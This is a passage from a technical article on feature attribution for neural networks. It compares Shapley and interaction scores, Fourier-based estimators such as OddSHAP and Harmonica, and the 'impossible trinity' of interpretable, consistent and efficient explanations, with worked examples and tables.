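where the sum runs over the sets T that contain S and have more than d features. Substituting the Fourier formula for each Möbius coefficient turns this into a sum of Fourier coefficients as well. The second part of the expression spreads the large conjunctions that the polynomial can't include over the smaller sets inside them.

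With d = 2, the running example gives these scores:

| Score | never | fails | impress | never, fails | never, impress | fails, impress | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banzhaf interaction | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 7 | −1 | 1 | 10.5 |
| Shapley interaction | 1.67 | 0.67 | 1.67 | 7 | −1 | 1 | 11 |
| Shapley–Taylor | −1 | −3 | 2 | 6.67 | −1.33 | 0.67 | 4 |
| Faith-Banzhaf | −1.5 | −3.5 | 1.5 | 7 | −1 | 1 | 3.5 |
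| Faith-Shap | −1.33 | −3.33 | 1.67 | 7 | −1 | 1 | 4 |

All five rows show a strong interaction between "never" and "fails", but the sign of the score for "never" alone differs between rows. In the Banzhaf and Shapley interaction rows, the score of "never" already contains a share of its interaction with "fails", so adding the pair's score counts that interaction again, and each row sums to far more than 4. In the other three rows, the pair has its own entry and the single-word scores describe what is left.

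### What separates the interaction scores

The linearity, symmetry, dummy and efficiency axioms extend from single features to sets, but the extended axioms don't determine a unique interaction score, so each proposed score adds another requirement.

The Shapley and Banzhaf interaction indices satisfy a recursive axiom, which requires a pair's score to equal the score of one feature when the other is always present, minus the first feature's score when the other is always absent. For example, the Shapley value of "never" is 5 when "fails" is always present and −2 when "fails" is always absent, so the pair's Shapley interaction score is 5 − (−2) = 7. Neither index satisfies efficiency for sets.

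Shapley–Taylor keeps efficiency and adds an interaction distribution axiom, which *Technical Note* (2020) states for functions that equal a constant c when every feature in a set T is present and 0 otherwise. Under this axiom, smaller sets inside T with fewer than d features get nothing, so all of c goes to the subsets of size d. In the running example, the triple's Möbius coefficient of 2 adds 0.67 to each pair and nothing to any word.

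Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar, who introduced the faithful scores in *Faith-Shap* (2022), object that the recursive axiom has almost no physical meaning and that the distribution axiom is unintuitive. They instead require the scores to be the coefficients of a polynomial that best fits v under some weighting of the masks. Only one score satisfies both this requirement and the four extended axioms, and its weighting must be the Shapley kernel. Faith-Banzhaf meets the fitting requirement with uniform weights but does not satisfy efficiency.

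Shapley–Taylor and Faith-Shap disagree, for example, on a conjunction of three features. Let v be 1 when all three are present and 0 otherwise, with d = 2. Shapley–Taylor gives 1/3 to each pair, so its polynomial predicts 1/3 on every mask with two features, where v is 0. Faith-Shap gives 1/2 to each pair and −1/6 to each feature. Its polynomial is off by 1/6 on each of the six masks between empty and full, and its total squared error is half that of Shapley–Taylor. However, its scores for single features are negative even though no feature in this function ever lowers the output.

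Kang and colleagues compared the scores as surrogates for DistilBERT, a small language model, on film reviews. They estimated the scores from roughly 16,000 to 28,000 masks per review and tested them on 10,000 fresh uniform masks. The three columns on the right are for surrogates that allow pairs of features.

| Words in the review | Banzhaf | Shapley | Faith-Banzhaf | Faith-Shap | Shapley–Taylor |
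|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8–15 | 0.84 | 0.62 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.72 |
| 16–31 | 0.75 | 0.20 | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.46 |
| 32–63 | 0.68 | −0.25 | 0.90 | 0.82 | −0.30 |

The entries are average R² values. Including pairs raises R² a great deal, and more so in long reviews. The order of the columns is less informative, because the evaluation uses uniform masks, the distribution for which the Banzhaf and Faith-Banzhaf surrogates are optimal. Kang and colleagues call the poor results of Shapley values unsurprising, since these values are designed for efficiency rather than faithfulness. Estimation error may also lower the R² of Shapley–Taylor, whose lower-order scores come from nearly empty masks.

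### Odd parts and paired masks

Since even-degree terms cancel in every Shapley value, time spent measuring them is wasted if Shapley values are all that the analyst wants. A simple choice of masks removes them. Let S^c be the complement of S, the mask that keeps exactly the features S removes. Going from S to S^c flips every x_i, which multiplies a parity term on k features by (−1)^k. Half the difference between the two outputs therefore contains only odd-degree terms, and half their sum contains only even-degree terms:

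v_odd(S) = [v(S) − v(S^c)]/2 and v_even(S) = [v(S) + v(S^c)]/2

In the running example, "impress" alone scores 2, and so does its complement, "never fails". On both masks, the odd part is therefore 0 and the even part, which does not affect Shapley values, is 2.

Practitioners have long sampled masks together with their complements because it made estimates more accurate. In random orders, the contributions of "never" are −1, 5, −3 and 5, which scatter widely around the true value of 1.67. Reversing an order puts "never" after the words that used to follow it. Averaging the contributions from an order and its reverse gives 2 when the contexts are the empty phrase and "fails impress", and 1 when they are the two single words. For the same number of network runs, this pairing makes the variance of the estimate 26 times lower.

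KernelSHAP needs a separate argument because it fits a regression instead of averaging contributions directly. Let o and e be the surrogate's errors on the odd and even parts of v at mask S. The total error is o + e at S and −o + e at S^c, and the squares of these sum to 2o² + 2e², with no cross term. If the weights are the same for S and S^c, as in the Shapley kernel, the regression splits into separate fits for the odd and even parts. Fumagalli and colleagues prove this for any list of terms whose span contains the odd and even parts of each term. Errors on the even part then don't affect the Shapley values.

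Fumagalli and colleagues state that pairing is not guaranteed to help, although it did in all their experiments. If v is already odd apart from a constant, the output on S determines the output on S^c, so the second run adds no information. More generally, a paired sample has half as many independent masks as an unpaired one of the same size.

### Polynomial and odd-only estimators

*PolySHAP* (Fumagalli, Witter and Musco, 2026) replaces KernelSHAP's linear function with a polynomial that includes interactions the analyst chooses. It fits the polynomial with the same kernel, then divides each interaction's weight equally among its features. The Faith-Shap weights above give "never" a value of −1.33 + 7/2 − 1/2 = 1.67.

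With all 2^n masks, this procedure returns the exact Shapley values regardless of which interactions the polynomial includes. The linear fit projects v onto the linear functions that match v on the full and empty inputs, and projecting v onto a larger set of polynomials first gives the same result. The interaction terms matter when the sample is small, because the variation in v that they capture no longer acts as noise.

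On 15 value functions from tabular, image and text models, with 30 inputs each, adding interactions reduced the error when masks were not paired, but adding all pairwise interactions had no effect with paired masks. *PolySHAP* proves that paired KernelSHAP and the paired degree-2 fit give identical Shapley estimates whenever the sample is large enough to determine the degree-2 fit. A special case is Mayer and Wüthrich's 2025 result that paired KernelSHAP is exact if v has no interactions among more than two inputs. Fumagalli and colleagues also conjectured that a paired fit of any odd degree k gives the same estimates as one of degree k + 1.

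The reason is clear in the parity basis, where raising the limit from an odd k to k + 1 adds only terms of even degree. Under paired masks, these terms are fitted separately with the rest of the even part, and they don't affect Shapley values. The *Odd Estimator* paper proves the conjecture this way. The pattern is harder to see with conjunctions because each one mixes odd and even parity terms.

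Triples are therefore the first extra terms that can help a paired fit, and an input with 101 features has 166,650 of them. PolySHAP with triples gave the best results on several small tabular problems. With 60 or more features, the sample was large enough to fit only a small fraction of the triples, and the improvement was modest.

Fumagalli and colleagues designed OddSHAP to choose the terms. The method runs the network on paired masks, fits an ensemble of decision trees to the outputs, and lists the ensemble's largest odd-degree Fourier coefficients. It then discards the ensemble and fits v_odd by weighted regression on the single features and the listed terms, using about one term for every ten masks. The regression constrains the odd coefficients to sum to half of v on the full input minus half of v(∅), so efficiency holds exactly. When there are fewer than ten masks per feature, the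 method instead returns the Shapley values of the tree ensemble.

The table gives its mean squared error on four of eight test problems, in units of 10^−5. LeverageSHAP is KernelSHAP with a better sampling scheme, and amounts to OddSHAP without interactions. RegressionMSR computes Shapley values from fitted trees and then corrects them using the trees' remaining errors.

| Model explained | Features | Masks | LeverageSHAP | RegressionMSR | OddSHAP |
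|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT, film reviews | 14 | 1,440 | 7.7 | 3.1 | 4.6 |
| Vision transformer, photographs | 16 | 1,705 | 3.5 | 1.0 | 1.3 |
| Tree ensemble, tumour data | 30 | 2,281 | 3.2 | 30 | 0.42 |
| Tree ensemble, health survey | 79 | 5,864 | 62 | 24 | 5.8 |

OddSHAP had the best average rank over all eight problems, 1.50, ahead of RegressionMSR at 2.62. Its clearest gains came on the six problems where the model was a tree ensemble, which favours a method that uses trees to find the important terms. RegressionMSR had the lower mean error on the other two problems, where the model was a neural network. These networks had so few features that an analyst could compute the Shapley values exactly by running all 16,384 or 65,536 masks. The results don't yet show that OddSHAP is the better choice for a neural network with a hundred features.

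An experiment on the number of terms supports the general approach. With 10,000 masks and about 1,000 terms, the error was at least six times lower than with single features alone, and 62 times lower on the tumour data. Using far more terms led to overfitting. Dropping pairing while still fitting only odd terms gave the worst accuracy of all the variants, as expected if the omitted even part acts as noise.

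A method by Zhou and colleagues also relies on even terms canceling, but it uses a fixed design of masks and assumes that no interaction involves five or more features. Its errors were lower than OddSHAP's on most of the tree ensembles with up to 60 features, but about 35 and 40 times higher on the two neural networks. This is indirect evidence that interactions among five or more features affect the networks' Shapley values.

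The function that OddSHAP fits should not itself serve as an explanation of v. In the running example, a perfect fit to the odd part has an R² of only 0.28 under uniform masks, because it leaves out "never fails". An analyst who wants both Shapley values and a faithful surrogate must also estimate the even terms.

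## Why a simple explanation cannot match the network on every subset

In the running example, the Shapley values add up to the score of the full phrase, but the linear surrogate built from them is far off on most of the other masks. The best linear surrogate has a smaller average error but gets the full phrase wrong. Zhang and colleagues presented this conflict at NeurIPS 2023 as an "impossible trinity", meaning that an explanation can't be interpretable, consistent and efficient at the same time.

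### Interpretable, consistent and efficient

The definitions start from a set G of functions that the analyst chooses to count as interpretable, such as all linear functions of the mask or all polynomials of degree 2. An interpretation algorithm takes the network and an input and returns a surrogate from G. In removal-based explanation, the possible inputs are the 2^n masked versions of one original, so the function to explain is v.

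The algorithm is consistent if it returns the same surrogate for every masked version it explains. It is efficient on a mask if the surrogate it returns for that mask matches the network's output on it. The trinity requires efficiency on every mask, whereas the efficiency axiom for Shapley values concerns only the full input.

An analyst can get efficiency on every mask by computing new Shapley values for each shortened phrase. These are the results for the four longest versions of the example:

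| Phrase explained | never | fails | impress | Sum | v |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| never, fails, impress | 1.67 | 0.67 | 1.67 | 4 | 4 |
| never, fails | 2 | 0 | – | 2 | 2 |
| never, impress | −2 | – | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| fails, impress | – | −3 | 2 | −1 | −1 |

The weights add up correctly in each case, but the weight of "never" changes from 1.67 to −2 when "fails" is removed. Zhang and colleagues illustrate this inconsistency with a doctor who consults an AI system about a diabetic patient. The system recommends 4 units of insulin and gives three positive test results the weights 1, 1 and 2. The doctor then asks about a patient with only the first two results and expects a recommendation near 2 units, the sum of their weights. The system instead recommends 3 units and gives each result a weight of 1.5.

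Consistency in this sense covers only masked versions of a single input. Zhang and colleagues distinguish it from a stronger "universal" consistency, under which an explanation of "I am happy" could also mention that the word "very" is missing. They leave universal consistency to future work.

### A different property with the same name

SHAP also has a consistency axiom, but it means something different. Lundberg and Lee compare two models on the same input. If, in every context, a feature's marginal contribution is at least as large in the second model as in the first, its score must not be lower in the second. *mSHAP* (2021) calls this property "consistency/monotonicity", and "monotonicity" is the clearer name.

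Shapley values are monotone because they are averages of marginal contributions with positive weights. If no contribution falls, the average can't fall either. The earlier Saabas method for trees violates monotonicity, according to *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (2018). But monotonicity doesn't restrict how the explanation of one network changes from mask to mask, so the table above doesn't violate it.

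Two theorems about explanations both hold because they use "consistency" for different properties. Lundberg and Lee prove that exactly one additive explanation has local accuracy (efficiency on the full input), missingness (a score of zero for features that the input lacks) and consistency (monotonicity between networks). *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (2025) restates this claim formally. Their theorem requires the explanation to match the network on only one mask, the full input. Zhang and colleagues prove that no interpretable explanation of a complex network is both efficient and consistent, which in their theorem would require one surrogate to match the network on all its masks.

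### The proof, and whether it restates the premise

The proof takes four steps.

1. Choose a v that is not in G, so v itself is not interpretable.
2. Suppose the algorithm is consistent. It then returns one surrogate g for every mask, and g is in G.
3. Suppose it is also efficient on every mask. Then g equals v on all 2^n masks.
4. Two functions that agree on every mask are the same function, so v is in G, which contradicts the first step.

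A consistent, interpretable surrogate therefore differs from v on at least one mask. The proof doesn't identify the mask or give the size of the error. It also doesn't rule out a surrogate that is exact on the full input and on many other masks.

An obvious objection is that the theorem restates its premise. Calling v uninterpretable already means that no interpretable function equals it, which is also the theorem's conclusion. The theorem's argument does not depend on neural networks, feature removal or Fourier analysis.

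The theorem depends heavily on the choice of G, as a workaround that Zhang and colleagues describe in an appendix shows. They argue that an infinitely large, perfectly trained and perfectly aligned language model would be interpretable, efficient and consistent, because it could serve as its own explanation. This argument assumes that the model is in G.

The theorem identifies quantities that an analyst can measure. Measuring them matters because a surrogate's error could range from a harmless 0.01 on one mask in a million to a large miss on half of them. In the example, the theorem applies equally to linear surrogates and those that include pairs, but the smallest possible mean squared error is 3.25 for linear surrogates and 0.0625 once pairs are allowed.

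The objection seems right about the theorem, but the reply is right about the measurements, which come from Parseval's identity and don't depend on the theorem. The no-free-lunch theorem of Han and colleagues already gives a more informative limit because it concerns the size of the error. It shows that any linear surrogate of the example is off by at least 2 on some mask. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) conclude from results of this kind that asking which of two conflicting explanations is correct usually amounts to asking which axioms one prefers, so a study should report its assumptions along with its scores.

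### Truthfulness and the truthful gap

A readable surrogate can't match v on every subset, so Zhang and colleagues ask that it be as accurate as its terms allow. The truthful gap measures how far a surrogate falls short of this. It is the sum of the squared coefficient errors on the listed terms, which equals the surrogate's mean squared error minus the smallest mean squared error that any readable function can achieve.

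The two linear surrogates of the example compare as follows:

| Words present | v | Built from Shapley values | Best linear |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 | −1.5 |
| never | −1 | 1.67 | 0 |
| fails | −3 | 0.67 | −1 |
| impress | 2 | 1.67 | 0 |
| never, fails | 2 | 2.33 | 0.5 |
| never, impress | −1 | 3.33 | 1.5 |
| fails, impress | −1 | 2.33 | 0.5 |
| never, fails, impress | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| **Mean squared error** | | 6.33 | 3.25 |
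| **R²** | | −0.43 | 0.27 |
| **Truthful gap** | | 3.08 | 0 |

The gap of 3.08 equals the difference between the two errors, and almost all of it comes from the constant. In the −1/+1 code, the Shapley surrogate's constant is 2, while the mean of v is 0.25, and the square of that difference is 3.06. The three word coefficients are each off by only 0.083, and the squares of those differences add up to 0.02.

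Each surrogate is closer to v on four of the eight masks. The best linear one is closer on average because its largest error is 2.5, compared with 4.33 for the other. But it isn't exact on any mask, so "truthful" is a misleading word for it. Zhang and colleagues write of a truthful surrogate that "what g conveys is true", if incomplete. That holds for its coefficients, which are correct averages over masks, but not for its predictions, including the score a reader gets by adding up the weights.

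The gap also measures how much error efficiency adds. A surrogate's prediction on the full input is the sum of its parity coefficients. Suppose the best surrogate has K terms, including the constant, and its prediction on the full input misses the network's output by δ. The correction that adds the least error adds δ/K to each coefficient and raises the mean squared error by δ²/K. For the linear surrogate, δ is 2 and K is 4, so an exact match on the full phrase raises the error from 3.25 to 4.25. The Shapley surrogate has a larger error because it must also match the empty phrase, and no linear surrogate that is exact on both has an error below 6.33.

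With a hundred features and linear terms, matching the network on the full input alone adds only δ²/101 to the error. Matching it on the empty input as well can add a large error however many features there are. In the −1/+1 code, a linear surrogate's constant is the average of its predictions on the full and empty inputs, so correcting both predictions shifts the constant by the average of the two misses. In the example, the misses are 2 and 1.5, so the constant shifts by 1.75, which accounts for 1.75² ≈ 3.06 of the gap.

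Reported truthful gaps may be inaccurate, because the estimation formula in an appendix by Zhang and colleagues squares the sum of the coefficient errors instead of summing their squares. For the Shapley surrogate, it would give 4.00 instead of 3.08. The formula can give zero for an untruthful surrogate whose errors cancel, and it can overestimate the true gap by a factor of up to K. This may explain why some gaps in their experiments are far larger than the corresponding mean squared errors, which is impossible under the definition.

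### The uncertainty principle

Zhang and colleagues offer two inequalities as quantitative versions of the trinity. The first resembles the uncertainty principle in physics, by which a particle's position and momentum can't both be sharply defined. For any surrogate g that differs from v,

(share of masks on which g ≠ v) × (number of Fourier coefficients on which they differ) ≥ 1

A short proof uses the difference h = v − g. Let M be the largest value of |h|, p the share of masks on which h is nonzero, and K the number of nonzero coefficients of h. On any mask, |h| is at most the sum of the absolute values of these coefficients. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, that sum is at most √K times the square root of the sum of their squares. By Parseval's identity, the sum of squares is the average of h², which is at most pM². So M ≤ √K · √p · M, and dividing by M and squaring gives pK ≥ 1.

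Both ways of deleting the triple term from the example reach this limit. Deleting the triple parity term makes the surrogate wrong on all eight masks but in only one Fourier coefficient, so the product is 1 × 1. Deleting the triple conjunction makes it wrong only on the full phrase, but an error confined to few masks has to spread over many coefficients, in this case all eight, so the product is 1/8 × 8.

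The inequality puts only a weak limit on explanations. If v has about 2^n nonzero coefficients, many of them tiny, then any short surrogate differs from v in nearly all of them. The bound then guarantees an error on only about one of the 2^n masks, which the trinity already guaranteed. The second factor also doesn't measure inconsistency as defined above, because it compares the surrogate with the network, not the explanations of two masks with each other.

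Zhang and colleagues call this way of counting too strict and use squared differences instead. The error then equals the distance between the coefficients, by Parseval's identity, so there is no trade-off between the two.

### A lower bound on error plus inconsistency

The second inequality compares explanations with one another. The analyst divides the masks into N non-overlapping regions and uses a separate surrogate g_i on region i. The average of these surrogates is ḡ, and the best single readable surrogate for all masks is g†. For any function h, ‖h‖ is its root mean square over all masks, and ‖h‖_i is the same quantity with only region i's squares in the sum, still divided by 2^n. The total error is the sum of ‖v − g_i‖_i over the regions, and the total inconsistency is the sum of ‖g_i − ḡ‖_i.

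The published argument runs

total error + total inconsistency ≥ Σ_i ‖v − ḡ‖_i ≥ Σ_i ‖v − g†‖_i = ‖v − g†‖

The first step is sound. It applies the triangle inequality in each region and adds up the results. Zhang and colleagues' proof covers only this step, and the other two can fail.

The last equality is false when one region contains only the full phrase and the other contains the remaining seven masks. For the best linear surrogate g†, the regional errors are 0.71 and 1.66, which add up to 2.37, while the overall error is √3.25 ≈ 1.80. The squares of the regional norms add up to the square of the overall norm, but the norms themselves usually add up to more than the overall norm.

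The middle step fails because g† minimises the overall error, not the sum of the regional errors. Suppose both regions use the linear surrogate that matches the full phrase with the lowest error. Then ḡ is that surrogate, and its regional errors of 0 and 2.06 add up to less than 2.37, contrary to the printed inequality.

The final bound can still be proved another way. A sum of nonnegative numbers is at least the root of the sum of their squares, so Σ_i ‖v − ḡ‖_i ≥ ‖v − ḡ‖. If the interpretable functions are those built from a fixed list of terms, the average ḡ uses the same terms and is interpretable too, so it can't fit v better than g†, and ‖v − ḡ‖ ≥ ‖v − g†‖. This last inequality can fail without a fixed list. If "interpretable" meant "at most three terms, whichever they are", an average of several surrogates could have more than three terms and fit better than any interpretable function.

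There is a simpler and stronger version. Let g* be the function that equals g_i on each region i. One use of the triangle inequality over all masks gives

‖v − g*‖ + ‖g* − ḡ‖ ≥ ‖v − ḡ‖ ≥ ‖v − g†‖

Adding up regional norms inflates the totals as the number of regions grows, and this version avoids that. For linear surrogates of the example, error plus inconsistency can't fall below 1.80:

| Explanation used on each mask | Error | Inconsistency | Total |
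|---|---|---|---|
| Best linear surrogate | 1.80 | 0 | 1.80 |
| Shapley surrogate of the full phrase | 2.52 | 0 | 2.52 |
| New Shapley values for each mask | 0 | 2.05 | 2.05 |
| Best linear surrogate, with its constant corrected for each mask | 0 | 1.80 | 1.80 |

The third row extends the table of shortened phrases above to all eight masks, giving missing words a weight of zero. In the fourth row, the corrections are the surrogate's errors, which average to zero, so ḡ is again the best linear surrogate. Correcting only half of each error gives an error of 0.90 and an inconsistency of 0.90. At the limit, each unit of error that the analyst removes adds one unit of inconsistency, a trade-off that the theorem did not quantify.

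The fourth row also shows a limitation of the measure. Eight surrogates with eight corrected constants are the original table of v in another form, not a simple explanation. Zhang and colleagues partly account for this with a second measure of inconsistency, the logarithm of the number of different surrogates. It is zero for one surrogate and close to n for methods that explain every mask separately. They point out that the count does not capture how much the surrogates differ, so an analyst needs both measures.

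### Did anyone offer Shapley values as a surrogate?

A defender of Shapley values can reject the whole comparison, because the Shapley value only divides the difference between v on the full input and v(∅) among the features. It does not estimate v for any other mask. Sarpong and Commey define attribution narrowly, as decomposing a single prediction into contributions from its features. Zhang and colleagues partly concede the point in an appendix, where they note that the Shapley interaction and Shapley–Taylor indices were not designed for consistency and do not specify how to extend an explanation to neighbouring masks. They therefore extend the explanations themselves, using the scores as polynomial coefficients.

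Zhang and colleagues show a SHAP explanation of a film review in which the word "very" has a weight of 15.0%, but removing it lowers the output by only 6.6%. If the weight is read narrowly, this difference isn't an error, because the weight is an average over many contexts and the deletion happens in just one.

The narrow reading fits the game theory better than it fits SHAP. Lundberg and Lee define an explanation model as "any interpretable approximation of the original model", and they want local methods to approximately match the network's output on masks close to the full input. They also obtain Shapley values by fitting a linear function to v over many masks. *Shapley Explanation Networks* (2021) likewise describes the additive methods as a local linear approximation over present-or-absent inputs, and *Prediction via Shapley Value Regression* (2025) calls the additive model an interpretable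 approximation of the game v.

Lundberg and Lee aimed for accuracy near the full input, so a test on uniform masks is stricter than their claim requires. The fair test is the earlier one on the full phrase and its single deletions, where the Shapley surrogate did even worse, with an R² of −0.67. The surrogate is exact on the full phrase and nearly right without "impress", but it predicts 3.33 without "fails" and 2.33 without "never", while the network outputs −1 in both cases.

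The scores aren't much easier to interpret if we stop treating them as a surrogate for the network. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) finds the Shapley value "conceptually limited for non-additive models", even when the features are independent. In one example with d features, each feature receives 1/d of the output, whatever its own value is. The same equal split occurs whenever v is zero for every subset except the full set. The shares correctly add up to the output, but they don't show the user that removing any one feature would reduce it to zero.

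## Estimating a chosen list of terms from sampled masks

The best surrogate on a chosen list of terms uses the Fourier coefficients of v, each of which is an average over all 2^n masks. An analyst who can run the network only a few thousand times has to estimate these coefficients. Two classical methods from learning theory are the Low-degree algorithm, which estimates each coefficient separately by averaging, and Harmonica, which fits all the terms together by regression. Zhang and colleagues tested both on removal-based explanations.

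### The Low-degree algorithm

Linial, Mansour and Nisan published the Low-degree algorithm in 1989. They designed it to learn functions computed by constant-depth circuits, according to *Low-degree learning and the metric entropy of polynomials* (2022). A survey, *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (2025), credits their paper with pioneering the use of Fourier analysis to learn from uniformly random examples.

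The algorithm draws T uniform masks and runs the network on each. For every set S on the list, it then averages v times the parity term over the sample:

α_S = (1/T) Σ_j v(mask j) χ_S(mask j)

The surrogate is the sum of α_S χ_S over the sets S on the list. The expected value of α_S is f̂(S), and the same T runs give the estimates for every set.

Haonan Zhang (2024), in *Three lectures on Fourier analysis and learning theory*, derives the number of masks this takes. Suppose |v| is at most B on every mask, so that each product in the average lies between −B and B. By Hoeffding's inequality, the probability that one coefficient is off by more than b is at most

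2 exp(−T b² / (2B²))

With K sets on the list, the probability that at least one coefficient is off by more than b is at most K times this. Setting that product equal to δ and solving for T gives

T ≥ (2B²/b²) ln(2K/δ)

The number of runs needed for a given accuracy per coefficient grows only logarithmically with the length of the list, so adding terms hardly raises it.

An image with 16 regions has 1 + 16 + 120 + 560 = 697 terms of degree at most 3. If |v| is at most 1, estimating all 697 coefficients to within 0.05 with 95% confidence requires 800 × ln(27,880), or about 8,190 masks out of 65,536 possible masks.

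Errors of up to 0.05 in each coefficient can still make the surrogate inaccurate. By Parseval's identity, the squared coefficient errors add to the surrogate's mean squared error, and across 697 coefficients they could total 697 × 0.05² ≈ 1.74. A surrogate that always predicted zero would have a mean squared error of at most 1. Guaranteeing that the squared coefficient errors total at most 0.1 would take about 142,700 sampled masks, more than twice the 65,536 that exist. Running the model on every possible mask would give the exact coefficients.

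The typical error is far smaller than the guaranteed bound. The variance of v·χ_S is the mean square of v minus f̂(S)², so the expected squared error of each coefficient is at most 1/T. With 8,190 masks, the expected total squared error over all 697 coefficients is at most 0.085. The figure of 1.74 is the total if every coefficient is off by the full 0.05.

For a fixed total error, the bound above grows as n^d log n for terms up to degree d. Haonan Zhang notes that researchers long believed this was the best possible. Eskenazis and Ivanisvili improved it to log n in *Learning low-degree functions from a logarithmic number of random queries* (2021) by discarding every estimate below a threshold. If |v| is at most 1, the squared coefficients sum to at most 1, so at most 1/a² of them can exceed a in absolute value, however many features there are. The Bohnenblust–Hille inequality limits how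 much the discarded coefficients contribute when v has low degree.

The number of masks must grow at least as fast as log n, even for single-feature functions. With T random masks, there is a 1/2^T probability that features 1 and 2 are present or absent together on every mask, in which case no algorithm can distinguish a network that outputs x_1 from one that outputs x_2. However, the theorem's constants are too large to guide how many masks to use in practice. For 16 features, degree 3 and a mean squared error of 0.1, they imply more than 1.5 billion masks.

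### From separate averages to regression

Suppose a network outputs 2x_1 and ignores feature 2. The sample contains three masks: both features present, only feature 1 present, and both absent. Since x_1 and x_2 agree on two of the three masks, the average of v·x_2 is (2 − 2 + 2)/3 = 0.67, although the true coefficient of x_2 is zero. A regression on the constant, x_1 and x_2 recovers 2x_1 exactly from the same masks.

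When each coefficient is estimated by a separate average over the sampled masks, every other term of v adds noise to the estimate. Fitting all the listed terms together by regression, with many more masks than terms, leaves only the unlisted terms as noise. But the list often has more terms than there are sampled masks, and then ordinary least squares has no unique solution.

Hazan, Klivans and Yuan (2017), in *Hyperparameter Optimization*, met this difficulty in a different problem, choosing the settings with which to train a neural network. They had 60 on/off settings, 21 of them dummies with no effect, which make 36,051 possible terms up to degree 3. Each stage of their search used only 300 training runs. Their algorithm, Harmonica, chooses the coefficients c_S that minimise

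Σ_j (g(mask j) − v(mask j))² + λ Σ_S |c_S|

The second sum is an ℓ1 penalty, which makes many coefficients exactly zero.

The effect of the penalty is easiest to see when the sample contains every mask once, so that the parity terms are exactly orthogonal on it. The regression then moves each average α_S towards zero by λ/(2T) and sets it to zero if it was smaller than that. For "never fails to impress", with all eight masks and λ = 8, the shift is 0.5 and the result is

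0.25x_A + 0.25x_C + 1.25x_A x_B

Harmonica finds the three largest terms but shrinks their coefficients. Its R² is 0.76, compared with 0.93 for the same terms with their true coefficients. A positive λ therefore leaves a truthful gap even when the analyst runs every mask. Refitting the selected terms without the penalty would remove this bias.

### When Harmonica's guarantee holds

The guarantee has two conditions. The squared coefficients outside the list must sum to at most ε/4, and the absolute values of all the coefficients must sum to at most s. Harmonica then reaches a mean squared error of at most ε with

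T = Õ((s²/ε) · log K)

masks, where Õ hides a constant and further logarithmic factors.

At most s²/ε coefficients can have an absolute value of at least ε/s, because the absolute values of all the coefficients sum to no more than s. If the smaller coefficients are discarded, their squares sum to at most ε, since each square is at most ε/s times the coefficient's absolute value. A function that meets the second condition is therefore close to a sparse one, even if it has many small coefficients. Hazan and colleagues give the conjunction as an example, since the absolute values of its many parity coefficients sum to only 1.

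So few masks can identify the right terms because the parity terms are orthonormal. The sample forms a matrix with one row per mask and one column per parity term, and each entry is +1 or −1. Multiplying two different columns row by row and averaging the products estimates the inner product of their parity terms, which is zero. With enough masks, every small group of columns is nearly orthogonal.

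When the columns are nearly orthogonal, only one sparse surrogate can fit the sampled outputs exactly. If two different ones did, their difference would also be sparse and would be zero on every sampled mask. But near-orthogonality makes the mean square of this difference over the sampled masks close to the sum of its squared coefficients, which is not zero. By a theorem of Rauhut, on which the guarantee relies, ℓ1 minimisation finds this one surrogate, and noise in the outputs causes a proportionate error in the coefficients.

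For a surrogate with mean squared error E, the Harmonica and Low-degree bounds on the number of samples both grow with 1/E. Zhang and colleagues give the rates as 1/ε for Harmonica and 1/ε² for Low-degree, but ε is the surrogate's mean squared error in the first bound and the error of a single coefficient in the second. In terms of E, the Low-degree bound is (2B²K/E) ln(2K/δ). The main difference between the bounds is that Harmonica has s² where Low-degree has K. If |v| is at most 1 and v contains only listed terms, s² is at most K by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, and it is much less when a few terms dominate.

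In practice, Harmonica's error on short film-review sentences was far below Low-degree's for the same number of masks, and it remained lower even when Low-degree used five times as many. This is unsurprising given how long the lists of terms are. A 20-word sentence has 1,351 terms up to degree 3. If the mean square of v is 0.5, the expected root-mean-square error of Low-degree from estimating those terms is about 0.58 with 2,000 masks and 0.26 with 10,000. Harmonica's error on these sentences averaged less than 0.1.

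The regression needs a column for every term, so it can require a lot of computation even with few masks. With terms up to degree 3, 100 features give 166,751 columns and 1,000 features give about 167 million.

### Parities or conjunctions as regression terms

The same penalised regression can use conjunctions, but their columns are far from orthogonal. Over uniform masks, the conjunction on three features has a correlation of 0.65 with the conjunction on any two of them, so it is often hard to tell from a sample of masks which of the two belongs in the surrogate. Large conjunctions also rarely equal 1. If v depends on ten features all being present, a sample of 1,000 uniform masks has a 38% chance of containing no mask with all ten.

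The penalty also depends on the basis. The parity coefficients of a single conjunction have absolute values that sum to 1, so converting a surrogate from conjunctions to parities never raises the sum of its absolute coefficients and often lowers it. In the running example, the sum falls from 16 to 4.5.

For the same limit on that sum, a parity regression can always fit the sampled masks at least as well as a conjunction regression. This may be why Kang and colleagues found that parity regressions were usually more faithful. The guarantee doesn't extend to new masks, where the parity regression's extra freedom could lead to overfitting.

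### Local and anchored versions

Because Harmonica spreads its accuracy over all masks, Zhang and colleagues propose Harmonica-local for users who care only about small changes to the input. It runs the same regression on masks near the full input. In their tests with at most four features removed, it was more accurate than Harmonica on those masks and much less accurate on the others. Harmonica's guarantee doesn't carry over, because parity terms are not orthonormal on masks near the full input. For example, with 16 features and at most four removed, each x_i averages about 0.54 instead of 0.

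Harmonica-anchor covers the whole space with several surrogates. It picks k random masks as anchors, assigns every sampled mask to its nearest anchor, and fits a separate regression to each group. The explanation differs between groups, so this version gives up some consistency for accuracy. More anchors leave fewer masks for each regression. On the review sentences with up to 16 words removed, nine anchors gave a slightly larger error than five.

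A constrained version penalizes differences between the surrogates' coefficients. With five anchors, the error over all masks of the review sentences was 0.081 without the penalty and rose to 0.085 and then 0.088 as the penalty increased. A single surrogate had an error of 0.099.

### Experiments on text and images

The experiments used three datasets. The features were words for SST-2, which consists of single sentences from film reviews, and sentences for IMDb, which has whole reviews. The text model was a small convolutional network. For ImageNet, the researchers explained the top class that ResNet-101 predicted for each of 1,000 photographs, with 16 image regions as features.

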